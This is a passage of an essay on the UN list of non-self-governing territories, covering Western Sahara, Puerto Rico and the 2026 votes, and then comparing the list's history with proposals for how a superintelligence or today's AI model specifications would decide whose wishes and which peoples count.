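Neither explanation works for the whole list. Tokelau stayed because of its own voting rule, although New Zealand was willing to let it go. The Falkland Islanders and Gibraltarians want to keep their British link, and Argentina and Spain, which claim the territories, would object if either left the list. Western Sahara's people have asked for a vote for half a century, but Morocco, which controls most of the land, will not allow one that offers independence as an option.

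### How Western Sahara lost its administering power

Spain agreed in 1960 to report on its Saharan colony, and the Special Committee included the colony in the 1963 list. From 1966 the Assembly asked Spain to hold a referendum under UN supervision. Spain delayed until 1974, when it counted about 74,000 inhabitants in a census and announced a vote for the following year.

Morocco and Mauritania both claimed the territory. At their urging, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the land had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it in the 1880s and, if not, what its legal ties had been with Morocco and the "Mauritanian entity". The Assembly also asked Spain to postpone the referendum while the Court considered the case.

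In its opinion of 16 October 1975, the Court found that the land had not been ownerless and that some of its tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco. It also found ties between the territory and the Mauritanian entity, including rights over land. But it did not find that either neighbour had held sovereignty, or that any of these ties should stop the people of the territory from deciding their own future. A UN mission had visited that spring and found overwhelming support for independence among the people it met.

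King Hassan II of Morocco presented the passage on allegiance as a victory and announced a march into the territory the same day. About 350,000 unarmed Moroccans took part in November. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, was dying, and on 14 November his government agreed in Madrid to share the administration with Morocco and Mauritania and then leave.

On 10 December the Assembly adopted two resolutions that are hard to reconcile, and each side could later cite the one it preferred. The Assembly voted 88 to none, with 41 abstentions, to ask Spain to arrange for self-determination under UN supervision. It also voted 56 to 42, with 34 abstentions, to take note of the Madrid agreement and ask the new interim administration to ensure that the inhabitants were consulted.

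Spain left in February 1976. Mauritania, under pressure from the Polisario's guerrillas, gave up its share in August 1979, and Morocco took that over too (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026).

The UN has never recognised Morocco as the administering power of Western Sahara. In 2002 Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, advised the Security Council that the Madrid agreement had not transferred sovereignty or the status of administering power, and that Spain could not have transferred that status on its own. A Spanish court reasoned in 2014 that Spain is therefore still the administering power in law, but Spain's government disagrees. As a result, no state sends reports on Western Sahara under Article 73(e) or answers to the General Assembly for what happens there.

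### A referendum without an agreed electorate

Morocco and the Polisario fought until 1991, when they accepted a ceasefire and a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. The UN sent a mission, known by its French initials MINURSO, to monitor the ceasefire and organise the referendum.

The UN never held the referendum because Morocco and the Polisario disagreed over who counted as the people of the territory, the question that Jennings had raised in 1956. The Polisario wanted to draw the voters from the Spanish census of 1974. Morocco put forward many thousands more people, most of them living in Morocco, who it said belonged to Saharan tribes. By early 2000 UN staff had interviewed almost 200,000 applicants and accepted 86,386, and more than 130,000 appeals were waiting.

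A later plan by James Baker, the UN's envoy and a former US Secretary of State, would have allowed many Moroccan settlers to vote after a few years of autonomy. The Polisario accepted it in 2003. Morocco refused because independence was still an option. In 2007 Morocco proposed permanent autonomy under its sovereignty. The population would be able to approve this plan in a referendum, but independence would not be an option.

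Several powerful states have since moved closer to Morocco's position on Western Sahara. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over the territory in December 2020, as part of a deal in which Morocco restored relations with Israel. Spain, France and Britain later endorsed Morocco's autonomy plan in varying terms.

### Resolution 2797 and the end of the UN mission

On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which the United States had drafted. Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) summarizes the resolution as accepting autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the "most feasible" solution. The Council called for talks based on Morocco's plan, but kept the aim of a mutually acceptable settlement that provides for self-determination.

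In January and February 2026 the UN envoy, Staffan de Mistura, helped bring Morocco, the Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania together for three rounds of direct negotiations in Washington and Madrid. Low-level fighting continued. A plan to support Sahrawi refugees in 2026 and 2027 needed $179 million, but donors had provided only $15 million for 2026 by the end of June, according to allAfrica.

On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft in the Council that would have reduced MINURSO and confirmed Morocco's plan as the basis for talks. The draft had won 11 votes. A Russian draft to extend the mission unchanged for a year then got 3 votes, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining. The mission began to close on 1 November, after 35 years without holding the referendum it was named for. *Morocco Lauds End of 35-Year Minurso Mission in Sahara* (allAfrica, 2026) quotes Morocco's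 royal cabinet calling this a step towards "the definitive closure of the Moroccan Sahara issue".

### Listed by the Assembly, negotiated elsewhere

Western Sahara remained on the list through all of this because the General Assembly controls the list, and Morocco's allies have never had a majority there for removing the territory. The Security Council, where five states have a veto, controlled the mission and has set the terms of the talks. A place on the list does not oblige the Council to organise a referendum or to insist on independence as an option. Article 12 of the Charter also discourages the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. Assembly members have read that article loosely, but their yearly resolution on Western Sahara still largely supports the Council's negotiations.

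The Sahrawis therefore have a recognised right to choose, but the negotiation starts from a plan with one main option, autonomy. If the Polisario accepted it under pressure and the inhabitants approved it in a vote with no alternative, the Assembly would have to decide whether that was self-determination. In West Papua, the Assembly accepted weaker evidence of what the inhabitants wanted.

The listing has still had practical effects outside the UN. In October 2024 the European Union's highest court struck down trade and fishing agreements with Morocco, so far as they covered Western Sahara, because the people of the territory had not consented. The court relied on the territory's separate status under the Charter, so European governments cannot simply treat the territory's fish and tomatoes as Moroccan, even though Morocco has controlled it for decades.

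### Puerto Rico after its removal

The Special Committee also examines one territory that is not on the list, Puerto Rico. In August 1972 it recognised the right of Puerto Ricans to "self-determination and independence", and it has returned to the subject regularly since. A Latin American and Caribbean group of states counted 43 resolutions and decisions on the territory by 2026. On 22 June that year more than 70 organisations and individuals testified, up from 51 in 2023. The committee then adopted a text from Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia without a vote. These figures are from Velez Gonzalez (2026), in *United States calls for ending UN decolonization committee, citing Puerto Rico hearings*.

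The United States objects that the Assembly removed Puerto Rico from the list in 1953 and that a committee of the Assembly has no right to ignore that decision. This is a good procedural argument, and when Cuba tried to put Puerto Rico on the Assembly's own agenda in 1982, members refused by 70 votes to 30, with 43 abstentions. But it is an odd argument for the United States to make, because in 1953 its delegate denied that the Assembly could decide a territory's status at all.

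The committee's defenders can answer that it has not put Puerto Rico back on the list, which only the Assembly could do, and that holding a hearing does not overrule anyone. The committee also has a reason to look again at the island's status, because Congress has kept so much power over it. Its emphasis on independence is harder to defend. In a non-binding vote in November 2024, about 59 per cent of Puerto Ricans who chose an option wanted statehood, about 30 per cent free association and about 12 per cent independence. A committee that listened mainly to petitioners for independence would get a poor idea of opinion on the island.

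### 15 October 2026

Tammy Bruce, the deputy US ambassador, took the American complaint to the Fourth Committee on 15 October 2026 and called for an end to the Special Committee's mandate. She said the committee "has outlived its original purpose", because more than 80 former colonies had joined the UN, and that Puerto Rico "shows this most clearly". She complained that members adopted the same texts every year and went on "yearly junkets to resorts in the Caribbean and South Pacific". The Special Committee had held that year's Caribbean seminar in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua.

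Bruce also argued that independence should not be the only outcome and that the committee "should not presume to speak for these peoples", as PINA's *U.S calls for end to UN decolonisation committee, criticises Pacific visits* (2026) reported. The Assembly accepted other outcomes in 1960, so the law already allowed them. Her argument has some force as a criticism of the committee's habits, and Fiji's speech on Tokelau four months earlier is a fair example of those habits.

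In the same speech, the US representative rejected criticism of the court ruling that had blocked Guam's vote and reaffirmed the American right to carry out military activities on the island. Because the United States has military interests in Guam, it is not a disinterested judge of whether UN oversight should end.

Pacific churches and politicians answered over the next two weeks. James Shri Bhagwan, who leads the Pacific Conference of Churches, said, "Our people are not props, and our homes are not junkets" (PINA's *Pacific churches reject U.S call to end UN decolonisation mandate* (2026)). He argued that the number of former colonies in the UN proves the process works, and that the process will be complete only when the peoples still on the list have freely decided their future. In French Polynesia, François Pihataae, president of the Ma'ohi Protestant Church, said that closing the committee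 would end "only the hearing" and not colonialism.

Pihataae also overstated the committee's role when he called it the one forum where colonised peoples are heard. His own church has spoken in the Fourth Committee and before the UN Human Rights Committee, according to PINA's *Ma’ohi Church opposes U.S bid to abolish UN decolonisation committee* (2026). In 2025 the Fourth Committee heard 171 petitioners and five representatives of listed territories during its main session. But the Fourth Committee relies on the Special Committee for many of its drafts on the territories and must also cover subjects such as Palestinian refugees and outer space.

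The governor's office on Guam responded more cautiously. It called the committee's procedures "a legitimate subject for discussion", but treated taking the forum away before Guam had made a real choice as a separate issue. Robert Underwood, who represented Guam in Congress from 1993 to 2003, warned island leaders that silence would look like agreement. PINA's *U.S targets UN decolonisation, silence may signal acceptance* (2026) reports both replies.

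### What the votes measured

The United States also asked for a recorded vote on all 23 drafts that day, including those that members usually adopt without one. The table compares the available results for Western Sahara and for a new text on "contemporary forms of colonialism" with the Assembly's votes of December 2025.

| Date and body | Subject of the text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
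| 5 December 2025, Assembly | Article 73(e) information | 174 | 2 | 3 |
| | American Samoa | 156 | 2 | 7 |
| | United States Virgin Islands | 155 | 2 | 7 |
| | Guam | 153 | 2 | 9 |
| | Carrying out the 1960 Declaration | 132 | 3 | 40 |
| | Support from UN specialised agencies | 124 | 2 | 51 |
| | International Day against Colonialism | 116 | 2 | 54 |
| | Western Sahara | No vote | | |
| 15 October 2026, Fourth Committee | Western Sahara | 152 | 2 | 7 |
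| | Contemporary forms of colonialism | 85 | 49 | 23 |
| 7 December 2026, Assembly | Western Sahara | 173 | 2 | 4 |
| | Contemporary forms of colonialism | 94 | 50 | 21 |

Bruce, for the United States, had shown that the consensus was not complete, but only Israel joined her government in voting against every draft in October. The text on Guam passed by 150 votes to 2, almost the same result as in the Assembly ten months earlier.

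On 7 December the full Assembly adopted the Western Sahara text by a wider margin. France, Britain, Brunei and the Maldives abstained, and 14 states did not take part, according to *173 países reafirman en Naciones Unidas que la descolonización sigue pendiente* (Observer, 2026), a post on a Spanish website that supports the Sahrawi cause. The text gained 21 votes after October, mostly because 18 more states voted. Cameroon, Honduras and Liberia also moved from abstention to approval. Liberia and Uganda had already told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour in October, according to *Después del Consejo de Seguridad, la palabra corresponde ahora a la Asamblea* (Observer, 2026).

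These votes therefore show no fall in support for keeping the territories on the list. The main divisions are over general statements about colonialism. In 2025 Britain joined the United States and Israel in voting against the text on the 1960 Declaration, and 40 states abstained. The text on contemporary colonialism, which is not about the list, divided members much more sharply. Russia led the drafting, four years after declaring that it had annexed four regions of Ukraine. The Russian foreign ministry said the text would help governments challenge Western sanctions and restrictions on technology, according to *俄外交部：西方投票反对联合国的反殖民主义决议暴露维持霸权企图* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. *La France, les États-Unis et 47 autres pays votent contre un texte* (Noude, 2026) lists France and the United States among the 49 states that opposed it in committee.

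The states that cast the 173 votes on Western Sahara disagreed considerably. Morocco voted in favour because the text refers to resolution 2797, although the text also keeps the territory on the decolonization agenda and accepts every option its people might freely choose. The Moroccan press had interpreted the October vote similarly, as in the headline *UN Fourth Committee Adopts Sahara Resolution Consecrating Resolution 2797* (Faouzi, 2026). Namibia also voted in favour, but its delegate rejected resolution 2797 and said that self-determination includes independence. The United States recognises Moroccan sovereignty but voted against the text because it was voting against all of the texts.

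An American motion to abolish the Special Committee would fail by a wide margin on these figures. Even if one passed, the list would survive, since the Assembly kept it for 15 years before the committee existed and the duty to report is in the Charter. Morocco's approach is more likely to succeed. Before the December vote its ambassador, Omar Hilale, spoke for a group that grew to 44 states, questioned whether some of the decolonization machinery should continue, and said that the Fourth Committee's approach to Western Sahara must change in 2027. He wants UN80, the cost-cutting reform that the Secretary-General began in 2025, to cover the committee's work, according to *Marruecos quiere cambiar en 2027 la resolución de Naciones Unidas* (Observer, 2026). Forty-four states are far from a majority, but Morocco would get most of what it wants, even with the territory still on the list, if the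 yearly text mentioned no option except autonomy.

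## Who would decide which groups a superintelligence recognises

For eighty years, the UN has decided which peoples' claims to self-determination it will consider. Some AI researchers have proposed that a superintelligence, which would be far more powerful than the UN, should take its goals from what people want. Its designers would also have to decide whose wishes count.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Designers could give such a system a fixed set of moral principles, but if they chose badly, it might be impossible to correct the mistake. Having the system defer to humanity is meant to avoid this.

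### Where the proposals count individuals and groups

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). He wanted the AI to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood Fred would give him box B. The AI would model each person's mind, predict what that person would want after learning more and growing up with others, and act where the predictions agreed.

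This method counts the wishes of individuals, but not by simple majority vote. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that the starting rules would not mention "whether Germany or France gets the Alsace-Lorraines". A people could therefore influence the result only through the wishes of its members.

Bostrom asks whose wishes this proposal should include. One option he gives is to start with all adults alive when the AI is created, then use the result to decide whether to include anyone else, such as future people or animals. This starting point also consists of individuals.

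Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view for an AI to find. Designers have to make three decisions first:

- **Standing:** whose views count. Designers must decide about children, violent criminals, future generations, animals and AI systems themselves.
- **Measurement:** how the AI learns what they think. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. Some implied that later gains matter more than present ones and others that they do not matter at all, partly because the researchers used different methods.
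- **Aggregation:** how the AI combines the views into one.

Baum discusses groups when he covers aggregation, the step of combining people's views. He warns that sorting people into groups before counting can change the result, as electoral districts do. But counting strictly by individual can let a majority override a minority's rights.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss the AI systems companies already sell, which developers train partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. They start with everyone a system will affect, and suggest asking a representative sample or elected delegates when asking everyone is impractical. In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known counting rules produce three different winners. They also warn that improvised methods could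 "marginalize significant groups of stakeholders" and give groups a reason to fight.

Later work has concentrated on how to combine people's views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the faults that voting theory has revealed in current methods. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik write in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers often combine people's views without acknowledging it.

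### The argument from the list

The history of the UN list suggests a problem for any proposal that a superintelligence should defer to peoples as well as individuals:

1. An AI that defers to peoples needs a rule for which groups are peoples.
2. The groups cannot choose this rule themselves without an earlier rule about which groups take part in the choice.
3. At the UN, governments that controlled the rule often used it for their own ends.
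4. Control of the rule would therefore be a source of power over a superintelligence.

The second premise is Jennings's objection to self-determination. Baum makes a similar point about "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", noting that women first got the vote in the United States because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers cannot leave such choices to the AI, because they have to tell it how to choose. The first premise extends his reasoning from individuals to peoples. None of these authors draws on the UN list, so the third premise and the conclusion are new inferences from its history.

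The record supports the word "often" in the third premise, but nothing stronger. Eight governments wrote the first list to suit themselves, and the later majority wrote criteria that excluded peoples inside its own members' borders. But Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu had little to gain from sponsoring French Polynesia, and they risked angering France. Abuse also looks more common in the record than it was, because governments argue most about the difficult cases. Most of the territories on the early lists did become independent.

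The conclusion depends on how much the AI would do for the peoples it recognised. Choosing which groups can speak does not give someone control over what they say. Spain has never persuaded the Gibraltarians to ask for Spanish rule. But China did silence Hong Kong at the UN by having it removed from the list. Whoever controls the rule mainly has the power to exclude groups, which comes close to a power to command only if they can exclude nearly everyone who disagrees.

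Four alternatives might avoid the problem. The table gives their effect on each step of the argument.

| Alternative | Does the AI need a rule for groups? | Who sets the earlier rule? | Can its authors use it for their own ends? | Where does the power go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only individuals | Not for worldwide questions, but often for local ones | Whoever defines an individual and an electorate | Less easily, if everyone alive counts | To whoever sets electorates and compares strength of feeling |
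| Let groups identify themselves | Only a minimal one | Whoever decides how much each group's view weighs | Yes, by splitting or inventing groups | To whoever sets the weights |
| Find groups statistically | Yes, in the form of a calculation | Whoever picks the participants, questions and method | Yes, and outsiders may not notice | To whoever designs the survey |
| Let the AI apply published criteria, with appeals | Yes, in public | Whoever writes the criteria and hears appeals | Yes in writing them, less in applying them | To the authors and the appeal body |

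### Counting only individuals

Counting only individuals is the strongest of the four options for questions that concern everyone. A rule that includes every living person is much harder to abuse than a rule about peoples, because governments seldom disagree about whether someone is a human being. With such a rule, the UN would also have avoided most of its arguments about definitions.

Counting only individuals works less well on questions about one place. An AI could settle the status of Gibraltar by counting the views of everyone in the world, of people in Spain and Gibraltar together, or of Gibraltarians alone. These counts would probably give different answers, so the AI would still have to decide which group is the people entitled to choose.

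Yudkowsky's method might avoid choosing an electorate, because the AI would consider how much each person cared. It would weigh the strong feelings of about 34,000 Gibraltarians against those of nearly 50 million Spaniards, most of whom probably care less. The outcome would depend on how the AI compared the strength of different people's feelings. Baum notes that this comparison is especially hard when people hold values they refuse to trade for anything else, and many people feel this way about their homeland.

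A small people would also have little protection. The 17 listed territories together hold about one in every 4,000 people in the world. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, but he still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting rules. He thought the programmers would then be imposing their own morality, which would amount to taking over the world. He considered a different safeguard, a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the machine but could not change its plans.

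Yudkowsky also had an answer to the problem of the earlier rule. The first rules would only be a starting point, and humanity's predicted wishes could replace them entirely, perhaps with rules that recognise peoples. He acknowledged that this did not make the programmers neutral, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He did not know whether different reasonable starting rules would lead to the same final ones.

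The second premise matters only if different reasonable starting rules would lead to different results. In that case, whoever wrote the first rule could affect every later choice, including the choice of which groups count. Nobody has shown whether the results would differ, and the UN's experience is a reason for caution. Any later Assembly could revise the principles of 1960, but the governments those principles favoured have had the votes to keep them.

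People could also try to change the population that the AI counts. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how someone could bias an AI by changing society's values before the AI learns them, including by changing who makes up society through fertility policy or even genocide. Settlement is a less extreme method with a long record in listed territories, where governments have argued for decades about whether people who arrived under their rule should vote.

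Yudkowsky proposed a way to check whether a rule is self-serving. He imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He thought he should follow the same advice, and that it would include counting everyone in the world. He did not apply the test to peoples, but it works for them too. Spain claims Gibraltar on grounds of territorial integrity but rejects Morocco's similar claim to Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast. Under this test, Spain would have to ask whether it would accept its own rule if Morocco had written it.

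### Letting groups identify themselves

An AI could recognise any group that calls itself a people. International law already relies partly on self-identification. The ILO's Convention 169 of 1989 makes it a fundamental criterion for deciding which groups are indigenous or tribal, though a group must also meet criteria based on its history or way of life.

This would have helped the Nagas, the West Papuans and the Chagossians, who could not get onto the list. It is the most direct answer to the third premise because it removes the gatekeeper. It may be enough if recognition brings only a hearing, since hearing an insincere group does little harm.

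Recognition becomes difficult when it brings votes, land or money, because a group that splits in two would get twice as much. The Soviet Union had three votes in the General Assembly because Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats. AI systems could make such tactics far easier. Baum points out that if AI systems had standing, copies of them could outnumber the human population. People could also use AI to fake a community with a language, a history and thousands of members.

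Designers could prevent this by weighting each group by its number of members, but that would be largely the same as counting individuals. It would also require someone to decide who belongs to each group and who can speak for it. Chagossians disagree among themselves, as do Hawaiian activists. An AI that accepted every claim would have to accept both Biafra's claim to its whole region and the objections of minorities there, so it would still need a rule for deciding between them.

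### Finding groups statistically

A computer can sort people by their opinions without anyone naming the groups in advance. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in 2023. Their method, Collective Constitutional AI, builds on a technique for training a model to follow a written set of principles, called a constitution. The company normally writes the constitution, but in this experiment members of the public supplied the principles.

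The process had five steps:

1. The research team chose American adults as the population. A survey company recruited about 1,000 of them, with a mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions similar to the country's.
2. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
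3. Polis compared the participants' voting patterns and found two opinion groups.
4. The team selected statements with high support in both groups, removed duplicates, and combined and rewrote the rest. This produced a constitution of 75 principles.
5. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on a constitution the company had written, then compared them.

The public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles for an AI, but weaker evidence that the AI follows them. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet tested how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

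*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together, so a statement that is popular in one group and unpopular in the other scores low. The table gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 participants, 800 with one set of views and 200 with another. It compares grouping them by their views with splitting them into two mixed halves.

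| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the 800 | 95% | 70% |
| Agreement among the 200 | 20% | 70% |
| Agreement among all 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Score if the 800 and the 200 are the two groups | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Score if each group contains 400 of the 800 and 100 of the 200 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Statement Y wins if the software separates the minority from the majority, and X wins if it does not, even though people's views are the same in both cases. Polis would normally separate them in a case this simple, because they vote so differently. But it can put a minority in a larger group if the minority is too small or differs from the majority only on questions nobody asked. Baum describes the same effect in electoral districts.

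People made most of the important choices before and after the software did its sorting. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four people led the work. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth ran the stage that collected opinions, and worked with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli to turn them into principles. The team chose a single country, which excluded more than 95 per cent of humanity. This was reasonable for a first experiment, and there is no sign that anyone tried to bias the result. But a less honest team could have biased it through the choice of participants or questions, and outsiders would have found that difficult to detect.

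Another problem is that the method groups people by how they vote, and people who vote alike need not share a history or want to govern themselves together. Gibraltarians and Falkland Islanders might well fall into one group, while the Chagossians could split into two. Small peoples can also be missed, since a sample of 1,000 Americans that included Guam in proportion to its population would, on average, contain less than one person from Guam. Statistical grouping can reveal disagreements and common ground, but an AI cannot use it to determine which groups have a right to decide their own future.

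### Published criteria with a right of appeal

The UN has had published criteria since 1960. Afterwards it failed mainly in applying them, because governments spared their friends and could wait years before acting. An impartial AI would have done better. For example, it would probably have told France to report on French Somaliland and the Comoros in 1960, when the Assembly named only Portugal's territories.

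But such an AI would also have turned away the Navajo, because the criteria require a territory to be geographically separate from the country that administers it. Applying an unfair rule impartially does not remove the advantage of having written it. The rule's author could no longer make exceptions for friends, but would still have decided which kinds of groups could qualify.

The AI would still need to interpret unclear cases, such as whether Russia or the whole Soviet Union was the country administering Uzbekistan. More intelligence would help it find facts, such as who controlled the cotton crop, but would not settle which interpretation is fair. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) takes the same view of AI values in general: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

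A right of appeal would improve on the UN's procedure. New Caledonia waited 39 years to return to the list and French Polynesia waited 66, and neither could start the process without a friendly government. An appeal could require the AI to give reasons and consider new evidence. But a right of appeal could not settle the second premise, since someone would have to hear the appeal. If the same AI heard it, there would be no independent check. A company, a court or an assembly of states would provide one, but would then have the final word on which groups count. The best choice seems to be a court whose judges the AI's owner could not appoint or dismiss, though states would have to agree on how to choose the judges.

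### Who writes the rules for AI models now

Companies write the documents that govern today's leading models. OpenAI published a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

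OpenAI's Model Spec sets an order of authority in which peoples and other groups have no place of their own. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level.

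In March 2026, OpenAI described how it writes the Spec. Any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also takes suggestions from outside, but it decides whom to ask and what to accept. The public can send comments, and the company has changed the text in response. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and adopted some of their suggestions.

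Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, the company's official processes settle disagreements about safety and oversight among those who instruct the model. The public experiment of 2023 had a small effect on an earlier version. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for Claude 3. The principle benefited disabled people as a group, but the company chose which of the public's principles to use.

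Both arrangements resemble the UN in 1946, when the governments that held colonies wrote the list and other members could only comment. This comparison is an inference from the two histories, and it is unfair to the companies in one respect, because they publish their rules to explain how a product behaves and nobody has asked them to decide which peoples have rights. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company never to let its models help with crimes against humanity, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps this commitment. The commitment protects groups from some of the worst harms but gives them no say in the rules.

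OpenAI's new text also conflicts with Yudkowsky's proposal. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against any model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The text also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. An AI built on Yudkowsky's plan would act on such a prediction about all of humanity. Under OpenAI's approach, people would have to make the choice themselves, which gives them more control but again raises the question of which people would choose. A similar question would arise if governments or a UN body wrote the text instead, and their record with the list is a reason to look closely at who would have a vote.

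### Where the comparison fails

A place on the UN list gets a people a hearing but very little enforcement, as the Sahrawis have found. If a superintelligence acted on the choices of the peoples it recognised, recognition would matter far more, and governments would have a stronger motive to control the rule for granting it than they ever had at the UN. If the superintelligence only listened and gave advice, the stakes could be as low as they are in the Special Committee.

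States could also change the list by vote, and did so over the objections of Portugal, Britain and France. The rules for a superintelligence might be much harder to change. Yudkowsky opposed starting with a separate AI decision for each individual, because no later decision could then rewrite the rules for everyone. A fixed list of peoples could create the same problem. Today's company documents, such as the Model Spec, have the opposite weakness, because a few people can change them within months. A good rule would need to be harder to change than the Model Spec but still let an overlooked people be heard.

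An AI might also hear claimants directly, which would be its most hopeful difference from the UN. A capable AI could read every petition, including those the Special Committee has to refuse. It could also ask each inhabitant what they want, in their own language, where people could answer safely. Governments would then lose much of the control they have at the UN through sponsorship and access. They could still block communications or frighten people into silence, and the AI would need some way to detect this.

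An AI could make many choices without recognising one group at another's expense. It could teach children in two languages or give two communities different advice without deciding which of them is a people. Territory is harder to share. If Chagossians and Mauritians disagreed about who should govern the Chagos Islands, an AI that had listened to every one of them would still need a rule for whose choice prevails.
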